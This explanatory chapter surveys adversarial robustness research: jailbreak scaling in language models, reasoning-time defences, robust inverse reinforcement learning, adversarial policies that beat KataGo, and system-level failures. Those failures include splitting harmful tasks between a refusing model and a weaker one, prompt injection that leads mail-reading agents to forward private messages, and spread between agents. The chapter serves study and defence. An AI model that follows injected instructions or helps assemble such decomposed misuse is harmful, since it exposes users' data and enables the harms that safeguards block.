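In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) mostly tested language models on classification tasks, such as spam detection, which avoided the problem of judging harm. The models came from two families and ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the input.

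Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on a task comparing word lengths, size made no difference. Larger models refused harmful requests more robustly, but these models had also had safety training, which Howe and colleagues think explains the trend.

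Adversarial training was much more effective. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall, because each round required more. The protection carried over only partly to new attacks. After training against strings at the end of the input, larger models also resisted strings placed slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

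Howe and colleagues then compared how much compute attackers and defenders need. For every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much compute as before to restore a 2% success rate. At a fixed model size, added compute therefore helps the attacker more than the defender.

Larger models shifted the balance towards defence. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates a long way from fairly small classifiers, and the comparison also leaves out how often each side needs that compute. A developer trains the model once, while these attackers had to optimise a new string for each message. But an attacker who finds a jailbreak that works on many requests also has to do the work only once.

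*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how many arithmetic operations an attack on a language model needs before it succeeds on half of a set of harmful requests. In one family of models, going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised this number twentyfold for GCG, from 20 to 400 trillion, but only 2.8 times for an attack that tries ready-made templates, from 8.2 to 22.8 trillion. An attacker can choose the method that needs fewer operations, so the larger model gained much less protection than the GCG figures suggest.

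Most of the twentyfold increase comes from model size. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so an attack with the same number of steps takes about 14 times as much compute. The study allowed at most ten steps, compared with the usual 500 for GCG, and a model that withstood ten might not withstand a full attack.

Later stages of training sometimes made models less robust. The table shows attack success within ten steps against four versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

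| Training completed | GCG | Prompts rewritten by another model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic training only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation of good answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Training on preferences between answers | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 54% | 79% | 90% |

Developers normally release the last version, which here was easier to attack than the one after imitation training. Part of the increase could come from the judge, a single 8-billion-parameter model, if it is more likely to count fluent, detailed answers as harmful. In another comparison, reinforcement learning aimed at safety lowered the success rate of rewritten prompts from 98% to 75% but raised that of GCG from 36% to 67%. Testing with only one of these attacks would have been misleading about the training's effect.

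### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them do this for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a team at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning made the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models, which had no adversarial training for the tasks, more robust.

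Longer reasoning usually helped a lot when the right behaviour was unambiguous. In one set of tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while an attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer. When the attacker's effort was fixed, the attacker's success rate tended towards zero as reasoning grew longer. The most demanding test removed the protection of discrete text by letting the attacker replace tokens with arbitrary lists of numbers and optimise them using gradients. Longer reasoning helped in nearly all of these tasks too, although an attacker with enough of these lists still often succeeded.

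Longer reasoning helped much less with requests for harmful information. An attacking model that could rephrase its requests succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because the company's policy allowed the model to answer many of the rephrased requests. That may be right, but it means that the clearest gains came on artificial tasks, and the results are weaker evidence about the misuse that most concerns developers.

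Some more realistic evidence comes from 40 human testers, who attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The trend is rough because the three middle levels all took about 16 attempts and each average rests on only 20 successful prompts. Doubling the number of attempts needed matters for a casual user but hardly for a determined attacker. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone willing to make 50 attempts would succeed at least once 99% of the time at the lowest level and 90% at the highest.

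Longer reasoning also improved an o1 model's accuracy on images that researchers had perturbed to fool Google's Bard. However, nobody optimised those images against o1, and attacks transferred from another model are a weak test of robustness.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results in 12 open models. Raising the reasoning limit of one model, QwQ-32B, from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of injected instructions it ignored from about 35% to 75%. Robustness to harmful requests hardly changed in any of the models.

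The effect reversed when attackers could read the reasoning. Suppose each token has a one-in-10,000 chance of revealing something the attacker wants. A chain of 100 tokens then has a 1% chance of revealing it, and a chain of 16,000 tokens has an 80% chance. In the experiments, another model's reasoning stayed free of such material in about 90% of cases at 100 tokens, but in less than 20% at 16,000. Wu and colleagues caution that the harm depends on the attacker's goal. A leaked password is harmful wherever it appears, but an injected instruction may do no damage if the model only mentions it while reasoning.

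Extra reasoning seems to add to robustness that a model already has. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports larger gains in models that were more robust to begin with, and proposes that reasoning helps more when the attacked inputs resemble the training data. If so, some adversarial training would make extra reasoning more effective. The proposal would also explain why reasoning cannot substitute for such training in a fragile model.

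On well-specified tasks, extra reasoning can favour the defender, unlike extra adversarial training at a fixed model size. But the defender has to spend the extra compute on every query, including the great majority that come from honest users.

### What Anthropic reported in 2026

Developers publish safety tests of new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, states that the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Like a failed attack on an image classifier, this does not prove that no successful attack exists. The card also describes separate classifiers that protect the model, which Anthropic set to block some harmless requests to widen the safety margin. They blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's classifiers had at launch, when Fable 5's safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions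 on average.

Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model without some of these safeguards. Its results on Anthropic's standard safety tests were mixed compared with those of its predecessor, Mythos 5. These tests do not measure robustness directly, because they cover ordinary requests on sensitive subjects as well as misuse, but the results do not suggest that a more capable model is automatically safer in every respect.

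The most specific figure is for the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 by July. Poireault reports that it blocks the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases". An attacker might still get through by trying many times, unless the classifier always gives the same verdict on similar prompts. The figure also describes a known technique, and *The Attacker Moves Second* shows that such a result can reveal little about new ones.

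Anthropic supplements the model's own refusals with other safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) explained that the two products again share the same underlying model, and that added safeguards in cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Organisations that want Mythos for work in those fields have to apply for access.

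## What does robustness mean for a network that acts and learns its goal from demonstrations?

A network that drives a car or plays a game makes a long series of decisions, each of which affects its next inputs. It can fail even when nobody tampers with those inputs, because the world may respond to its actions differently than it did in training, or an opponent may steer it into situations it handles badly.

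### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe such tasks as Markov decision processes. At each step, the environment is in some state s, and the agent chooses an action a. The transition dynamics T(s′|s, a) are the probabilities of each possible next state s′. A reward R(s) measures how desirable a state is, and a policy sets the probability of each action in each state. A good policy has a high expected return, which is the average of

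R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step after the first adds up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, or 9.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy. For a task like driving, it is hard to write down a reward that covers everything that matters, so inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from an expert's demonstrations. In a common version, maximum causal entropy, the learner looks for a policy that visits each state as often as the expert does, discounting later visits. If several policies do this, it chooses the most random one.

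The method works because a policy's return depends only on how often it visits each state. If ρ(s) is the discounted share of time spent in state s, the return is Σρ(s)R(s)/(1 − γ). A learner that matches the expert's ρ therefore earns the expert's return, even if its estimate of the reward is wrong.

### When the expert's world works differently

Almost all of these methods assume that the expert and the learner face the same transition dynamics. But a self-driving car might have to learn from demonstrations in a car with different brakes or tyres. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) calculated how much such a mismatch can reduce the learner's performance and proposed a remedy.

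In this setting, the expert and the learner have the same states, actions and true reward but different dynamics, T^E and T^L. The learner is given how often the expert visited each state, but it cannot act in the expert's environment. It ignores the expert's actions because the right action depends on the dynamics. For example, a driver with weak brakes has to brake earlier to stop at the same line.

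The distance d between the two sets of dynamics is the largest total difference in next-state probabilities for any state and action:

d = max over s, a of Σ |T^L(s′|s, a) − T^E(s′|s, a)|.

d ranges from 0 to 2. If an action always succeeds in one environment and fails 10% of the time in the other, the probabilities of success and failure each differ by 0.1, which makes d 0.2.

Viano and colleagues compare the learner with an ideal one that receives demonstrations from its own environment. They prove that the mismatch costs the learner at most

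γR/(1 − γ)² · d,

where R is the largest absolute value of the true reward. The proof is short. The ideal learner earns the best return possible in its own environment. The other learner matches the expert's visits, so it earns the best return possible in the expert's environment. The loss is the difference between these two returns, and an earlier theorem limits how far a change in dynamics can move the best possible return.

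### A learner that copies accidents

Viano and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-state example. The agent starts in a state with reward 0 and makes one choice. Action 1 leads to a good state with reward 1, action 2 leads to a bad state with reward −1, and the agent then stays there forever. Both actions always work in the learner's environment, but suppose that in the expert's environment action 1 leads to the bad state 10% of the time.

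The expert always chooses action 1, but its demonstrations end in the bad state 10% of the time. The ordinary learner has to match that rate. Action 1 never fails in the learner's environment, so the learner can only reach the bad state by choosing action 2, which it does 10% of the time. It copies the expert's accidents as if they were intended. With γ = 0.9, its return is 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 9 = 7.2 instead of 9, a loss of 1.8.

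The general bound for this case is 0.9 × 1/0.1² × 0.2 = 18. This is uninformative because the worst possible policy earns −9 and the best earns 9, so no policy could lose more than 18. In general, two policies' returns can differ by at most 2R/(1 − γ), and the theorem gives a tighter bound only if d is below 2(1 − γ)/γ. That threshold is 0.22 for γ = 0.9 but only 0.02 for γ = 0.99. A d of 0.02 corresponds to an action that goes wrong 1% of the time.

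Viano and colleagues nevertheless call the bound tight, and they cite this example as evidence in an appendix. The loss in the example is γ/(1 − γ) · d, which is 1 − γ times the bound. The bound is therefore ten times the loss here, and with γ = 0.99 it would be a hundred times the loss. The example proves that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch d, so no valid bound could grow more slowly with d, but it does not show that a learner can lose as much as the bound allows.

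The theorem also assumes that the learner can match the expert's visits exactly, which is sometimes impossible. If the two environments are swapped, action 1 always works for the expert but fails 10% of the time for the learner. The expert then always reaches the good state, while the learner can reach it at most 90% of the time. Viano and colleagues give a necessary condition for an exact match, which is that a set of linear equations has a solution. The condition is not sufficient, because it allows negative probabilities. In the swapped example, the solution gives action 1 a probability of 1.11 and action 2 a probability of −0.11.

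### Training with an opponent

The remedy is to train the learner, called the player, alongside an opponent. At each step, the player's action takes effect with probability α; otherwise, the opponent makes the worst move available. Together they must match the expert's visits, and only the player's policy is used after training.

In the three-state example, an opponent with a strength of 10% always chooses action 2. This accounts for all the expert's visits to the bad state, so the player can choose action 1 every time. When the player then acts without the opponent, it earns the full 9. A weaker opponent accounts for only some of those visits, and the player copies the rest.

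| Learner | Chooses action 1 | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations from its own environment | 100% | 9 | 0 |
| Ordinary, with mismatch | 90% | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Robust, opponent strength 5% | 94.7% | 8.05 | 0.95 |
| Robust, opponent strength 10% | 100% | 9 | 0 |

For larger problems, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the reward of every state, and with some policy for the player and the opponent.
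2. Compute how often the two together visit each state in the learner's environment.
3. Raise the estimated reward of states that they visit less often than the expert did, and lower it for states that they visit more often.
4. Solve the game between them for the new rewards. The player maximises its return plus a bonus for randomness, and the opponent minimises the same total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the visits match, then discard the opponent.

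Step 4 uses dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. For every pair of actions, the algorithm computes

Q(s, a, b) = R(s) + γ Σ [αT^L(s′|s, a) + (1 − α)T^L(s′|s, b)] V(s′),

where a is the player's action, b is the opponent's and V(s′) is the current value of the next state. It then updates the value of s to V(s) = log Σₐ exp(min_b Q(s, a, b)). The minimum represents the opponent's best reply. The logarithm and exponential make the player favour better actions without always choosing the single best one.

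The theory gives the robust learner a weaker guarantee than the ordinary one. The bound on its loss is R/(1 − γ)² · [γd + 2(1 − α)], which is 38 in the three-state example, although the actual loss is zero. Viano and colleagues acknowledge the weaker guarantee, and show that a suitable α can give the robust learner the better bound in some problems where exact matching is impossible.

The example also favours the method, because the expert's accidents lead exactly where the opponent would go. An opponent can only choose among the learner's own actions, so it cannot imitate every change in dynamics. Experiments with other kinds of accident are therefore a more useful test.

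### Results on grids

Viano and colleagues tested the method on four GridWorld environments, in which an agent moves one cell at a time across a square grid and each cell has its own reward. They added noise by sending the agent to a random cell with a probability that ranged from 0 to 20% for the expert and 0 to 10% for the learner. They compared the robust learner with an ordinary one and with an ideal policy computed from the true reward.

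The ordinary learner's return fell as the expert's environment became noisier, while the robust learner stayed close to the ideal. This is better evidence than the three-state example, because no opponent limited to single steps can reproduce a jump across the grid. The general bound can't explain this result. At the γ = 0.99 used in these experiments, the bound stops being informative when d reaches about 0.02, and even a five-point difference in noise makes d almost 0.1.

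The robust learner also did better in Objectworld, where a neural network has to learn a reward that depends on the distance to coloured objects. Cells near a blue object have a reward of −2 unless a green object is also close, and each object has an inner colour that doesn't affect the reward. The robust method did better again in a continuous space where the environment sometimes overrode the agent's action and pushed the agent towards a region of low reward. However, the method's opponent causes similar accidents during training.

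When the expert's environment had little noise, the robust learner sometimes did slightly worse than the ordinary one because it was trained to handle accidents that were not in the demonstrations. Adversarial training can similarly lower a classifier's accuracy on unaltered images.

The main comparison shows the robust learner with whichever of four opponent strengths, from 5% to 20%, worked best, but a developer would have to choose the strength in advance. Viano and colleagues recommend about half of d, and a separate experiment supports this. With 5% noise in the learner's environment, an opponent strength of 5% kept the return stable until the expert's noise passed 10%, and a strength of 10% kept it stable up to 15%. Beyond these points, the return fell steadily. Too strong an opponent reduced the return only a little, so it is safer to guess too high than too low. But any estimate of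 d requires some knowledge of the expert's dynamics, which the learner is not supposed to have. Viano and colleagues suggest inferring them roughly from the demonstrations and using the opponent to handle the remaining error.

### From a wrong simulator to the real environment

A robot developer often has the opposite problem. The demonstrations come from the real environment where the robot will work, but the robot trains in an imperfect simulator. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to this case in *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification*. Their learner receives ten demonstrations that contain states but no actions.

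Large problems have too many states to count the visits to each, so a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's movements between states from the learner's. The learner earns a reward for movements that look like the expert's. The robust version adds an opponent that sometimes takes control.

The tests used five simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker and a double pendulum. In the training simulator, mass or joint friction was between half and twice the correct value. Policies learned with a suitable opponent transferred to the correct settings better than those from the ordinary method. They also performed better when the researchers changed mass or friction again at test time.

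The "real" environment in these experiments was itself a simulation with default settings, and each result averages only three training runs. Viano and colleagues also chose the opponent strength separately for each mismatch by testing finished policies in the deployment environment. The candidates included a strength of zero, which is essentially the ordinary method, so choosing the best of them favours the robust method. They report that this selection did not bias the results in a check on a separate grid task. They also point out that testing a few finished policies takes far less real-world experience than training there. With a physical robot, though, a badly chosen strength could still cause an accident during those tests.

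Both papers use an opponent only during training, to simulate changed dynamics. The agent always receives its true state, so the results do not cover adversarial inputs, such as a perturbed camera image. They also do not show how the agent would perform against someone who studies its policy to exploit it.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to bad play

Games are a natural place to study that last threat. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and compete to control the larger area. KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, a method called self-play. One might expect self-play to produce robustness, since every game has an opponent that is trying to win.

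Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs called adversarial policies specifically to beat KataGo. These programs make only legal moves, so the threat model needs no perturbation budget. The attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot see its parameters, and KataGo does not learn during the attack.

The attacking program learned by playing against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. Go programs choose moves by searching through possible continuations, and they normally treat the opponent as choosing moves the same way. The attacker's search instead used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

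The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

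They repeated the attack against the patched program and found a deeper weakness. The new "cyclic" attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

More search helped KataGo only partly. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions that the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, unpatched KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans, yet it lost 97.3% of games. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

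The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, so its success against KataGo depends on a specific blind spot. KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents did not reveal it. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) reports a milder case in a card game. Agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them, although this result comes from only one training run per agent.

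People can use the cyclic attack too. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned it from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally a hopeless handicap. The attacking program won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against. Those rates are low, but higher than expected for such a weak player, which should win almost no games against them.

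### Attempts to defend Go programs

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, a new version with only 32 visits won all 50 games against the original attacker. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They regarded Go as a favourable case for robustness because the program is far stronger than people, the attacker has few possible moves, and making the program robust need not weaken its ordinary play. People can also explain to a beginner how to avoid the cyclic attack.

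The first defence was KataGo's own continued training on cyclic positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which a new attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat that attacker. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Convolutional networks process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make them misjudge large rings.

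The table shows how successful newly trained or retrained attackers were. The amount of search matters because some attacks work only against a program that searches little.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
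| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, last attacker of the contest | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack is the only one in the table that does not use a ring. It leads KataGo to give up two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

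After the nine-round contest, KataGo could beat every attacker it had trained against, usually more than 95% of the time, but it had not learned a general understanding of rings. The new attacker in the table had never played the intermediate versions and used less than 5% of the defended program's training computation, yet it found a cyclic attack that worked at 512 visits. That attack almost stopped working at 4,096 visits, so the defence and the search together gave real protection against it. The last attacker of the contest was more effective at high search, but took 26% of the defended program's computation to train. People find the variants similar and about equally easy to answer. In a comment on *Beyond the Board Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, KataGo's developer classes both the new attacker's method and the attack on the vision transformer as cyclic attacks.

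With enough search, the vision transformer reached the level of top human players, but it was also vulnerable. Even the original attacker, trained only against a convolutional network, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Convolution is therefore not the main cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better. *ResTNet* (2024) combined the two designs and significantly reduced the cyclic attack's average success rate from 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe the combined network as more robust but still vulnerable on a set of known cyclic positions. A test on known positions cannot show how the network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

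Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the blind spot, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never see the positions that would expose a shared mistake. That would not explain why the blind spot survived so much training on cyclic positions. The network seems to learn to recognize particular kinds of ring rather than rings in general. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the same failure may not occur in every game.

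The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack, and defending against any one fixed attacker took little computation. In the nine-round contest, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose faster ways to generate varied attacks, so that a program can train against many more of them. They also suggest training against a population of different strategies, or letting a program keep learning while people use it, so that an attacker could not practise against a fixed copy and expect the same trick to keep working.

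## Why can a system fail when each of its models is robust?

Some attacks on KataGo worked when the program searched little and failed when it searched more, so testing its network alone would have been a poor guide to the whole program's robustness. Most AI products combine a model with much more than a search procedure, including other models, ordinary software, web pages and people. Model-level robustness is the robustness of one network's outputs, while system-level robustness is that of the whole product or process that uses the network.

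A robust accuracy of 70% describes one network, tested on one set of inputs, against perturbations within one budget. These conditions may not hold when the network is part of a larger system. Its inputs may come from another model instead of a collection of photographs. A perturbation that is within the budget at the camera may far exceed it by the time it reaches the network. The next component may also use more of the network's output than the test covered.

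### Three models at 70%

Suppose a product contains three models, each robust on 70% of inputs, and an error by any one of them breaks the product. An attacker can make each model fail on the other 30%. If these are the same inputs for all three models, the product is robust on 70% of inputs. If the failures are independent, it is robust on 0.7³, or 34.3%. If no two models fail on the same input, it is robust on 10%, because the attacker can break it on the other 90%.

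In general, if n models have robust accuracies r₁, …, rₙ, the product's robust accuracy R lies in the range

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − rᵢ)) ≤ R ≤ min rᵢ.

If a system fails whenever any of its ten models fails, and each model is robust on 95% of inputs, the system is robust on between 50% and 95% of inputs. If the models' failures are independent, the figure is 59.9%, and each model would need to be robust on 99.5% of inputs for the system to reach 95%.

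Robust image classifiers tend to fail on the same images, so three similar classifiers would probably end up nearer 70% than 10%. Models that do different jobs are less likely to fail on the same inputs. Designers use redundancy because a product that breaks only when several models fail together breaks less often than one that any single failure can break.

The lower limit of 10% holds only if every model receives the attacked input directly, within the budget of its own test, and the product works whenever all three models are right. If either condition fails, robust accuracy can fall to zero.

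### How a small change grows

Ordinary software can enlarge a perturbation before it reaches a model, even when the software works as intended. Suppose a night camera records colour values only between 0.1 and 0.2, and its software stretches this range to run from 0 to 1. This makes every difference between values ten times as large. A perturbation of 8/255 at the camera can therefore reach the classifier as 80/255, and a certificate of robustness to perturbations of up to 8/255 no longer applies.

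A network can pass its own robustness test while its output still varies enough to disrupt the next network. Suppose one network finds road signs in a picture and a second classifies the cropped signs. Testers usually accept the first network's box if it overlaps the true box enough, so a box that moves by one pixel still counts as correct. But moving the box also shifts the crop, and even a one-pixel shift can change the crop by far more than the second network's robustness test covers.

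Robust accuracy also depends only on which class has the highest score. If an attack lowers the probability of "pedestrian" from 0.95 to 0.55, the classifier is still right and counts as robust on that picture, but braking software that requires a probability of 0.6 will not brake.

Errors can also build up over time. Suppose a robot tracks its position by adding up estimates of its own movements, each of which may be wrong by 1 mm. After 1,000 estimates, the total is typically off by about 3 cm if the errors are random, but by a metre if an attacker pushes every estimate in the same direction.

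*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri) expects this kind of growth in vehicles and robots, where perception feeds planning and control with little human oversight. It argues that combining sensors or computing a route can amplify an error. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (Radanliev, Santos and Maple) similarly treats robustness as a property of an agent interacting with its environment over time, and concludes that no single defence protects perception, reasoning and action together. However, its experiments were two standard attacks on two image classifiers, and it presents its claims about more autonomous agents as hypotheses.

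The examples above show that a fragile system can contain a robust part. We know much less about how often an attacker could exploit this in a real vehicle, because most research has tested models in isolation. Even in Lopez Pellicer and colleagues' review, only 79 of 237 papers were specifically about autonomous systems.

### The attacker chooses where to push

An attacker who needs only one failure will look for the weakest part. If a developer raises the robustness of one of the three independent models from 70% to 95% of inputs, all three are robust on 46.6% of inputs instead of 34.3%. This helps if the attacker has to use whatever input comes along, but it does not help if the attacker can choose the input, because plenty of inputs still break the other two models.

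In the Go experiments, for example, researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early. The next attacker they trained won by capturing rings of stones instead.

Products that route requests to several models can give the attacker a similar choice. At its launch, Claude Fable 5 routed requests by topic, so a user's wording helped determine which model answered. If an attacker can phrase the same request in ways that reach different models, the product is only as robust on that request as the weakest of them.

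### Harmless answers that are harmful together

The weak part may be outside the product. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied an attacker with access to a very capable model that refuses harmful requests and a less capable one that will do almost anything. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but innocent part with an easy part that is harmful. The attacker gives the difficult part to the capable model and the easy part to the weaker one.

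In the main experiment, the attacker wanted working code with a deliberate security flaw. Jones and colleagues used 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each, for 300 tasks. The capable model wrote sound code without being told about the flaw, and the weaker model then edited the code to add it. As a control, they had a single model do both steps, to check that the benefit came from combining models and not just from splitting the task.

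They used the same approach to make explicit images, combining an image generator with a weaker model that edits pictures. For hacking scripts, the split was less obvious, so they automated it. The weaker model proposed related but harmless tasks, the capable model solved them, and the weaker model used the solutions as examples. The table gives the better of the two single-model results, with and without splitting the task.

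| Task | Weaker model | Capable model | Weaker alone | Capable alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Llama 2 70B | Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Flawed code | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0.0% | 49.7% |
| Flawed code | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 30.0% |
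| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |

The capable model never had to produce anything it should have refused, only sound code and harmless pictures. This involved no adversarial example or jailbreak, so making the model perfectly robust to both would not have changed the result.

The evidence is stronger for code and images than for hacking scripts. GPT-4 judged the code and the scripts, and may sometimes have been wrong about whether a program would run, but the attacker did not optimise against it. The rise from 3.3% to 42.7% on 300 code tasks is too large to be chance. The researchers labelled the images themselves, without knowing which method had made each one. For hacking scripts, successes rose only from 14 to 28 on 130 tasks, and that was for the best of several combinations.

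"Safe" also has two meanings here. The capable model was safe because it refused, while the weaker one was safe only to the extent that it couldn't do the tasks. Even without help, Mistral 7B produced flawed code on almost a quarter of them.

Jones and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because success generally rose when either model was more capable. They are probably right about the total amount of misuse, but the share due to combining models is harder to predict. Claude 3 Opus added 39 points to Llama 2 70B's score but only 6 to Mixtral's, and if the weaker model can do the whole task, there is no need to combine it with another. Jones and colleagues did not thoroughly try to jailbreak the capable models, and they acknowledge that a good jailbreak might have worked better than a combination on some tasks.

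A model's safety test can go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because someone could combine the model with any new one that another developer releases. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend testing combinations for as long as a model is in use.

### When the model can act

In those experiments, the attacker was the user. Agents, which are language models that can operate tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment service, also expose their users to attacks by strangers. The model receives the user's request and the material it has to read as one sequence of tokens, so anyone who wrote a web page or email that the agent reads can attempt a prompt injection by putting instructions in it.

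The same mistake can be trivial or serious depending on which tools the model can use. If a model without tools follows an instruction hidden in a web page, the user gets a strange answer. A model with access to the user's mailbox could forward the user's private messages to the attacker. The two models may score the same on a prompt injection test, because the test does not measure what the surrounding software allows a model to do.

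The scores themselves are not reassuring. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks nearly always succeeded against models trained to ignore injected instructions, although a typical criminal has less computing power and may succeed much less often.

Even a very low failure rate adds up over many inputs. Suppose an agent ignores 99% of injected instructions and reads 100 pages that each contain one. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that it follows at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If it ignores 99.9%, the probability is still 9.5%. An attacker can also publish one page for many agents to read. If 10,000 agents read it and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of obeying, about ten will obey.

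A perturbation budget cannot describe this attack. Users often want an agent to follow instructions that someone else wrote, such as the installation steps on a software company's website. Whether the agent should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and the agent may not be able to tell either from the words alone.

### From one agent to the next

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's messages. Makris, Fournaris and colleagues (2025) warn in *CoEvolution* that one system fooled by an adversarial input could pass false information to every system connected to it. They give this risk as a reason for their project but do not measure it. A simple model shows what the risk would depend on.

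Suppose an attacker takes over one agent, which sends a harmful message to k others. Each recipient obeys with probability p, and those that obey send the message to k more agents. Each compromised agent thus compromises kp others on average. If p is 4% and k is 20, kp is 0.8, and the attack usually dies out after reaching an average of five agents, including the first. If k is 50, kp is 2, and after five rounds the attacker controls 63 agents on average. The agents ignore 96% of harmful messages in both cases, so the difference comes only from how many agents each one can message.

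The model assumes that nobody notices the attack, that the team is large enough for it to keep reaching new agents, and that agents respond independently. The last assumption is probably too optimistic. Many teams consist of copies of one model, and a message that fools one copy is likely to fool the others, much as adversarial examples transfer between similar image classifiers. For a message that an attacker has already found to work, p may be far higher than the average measured in a test.

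### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the company's own AI tools played a part. The company's report, published five days later, describes a campaign that began in June. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool he had found through a search engine. Binance detected the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned what he did and who he worked with.

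In September they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and sent him a coding test that contained malware, which the company's security software did not detect. On October 20, they used his computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions. They emptied the first five wallets within four minutes.

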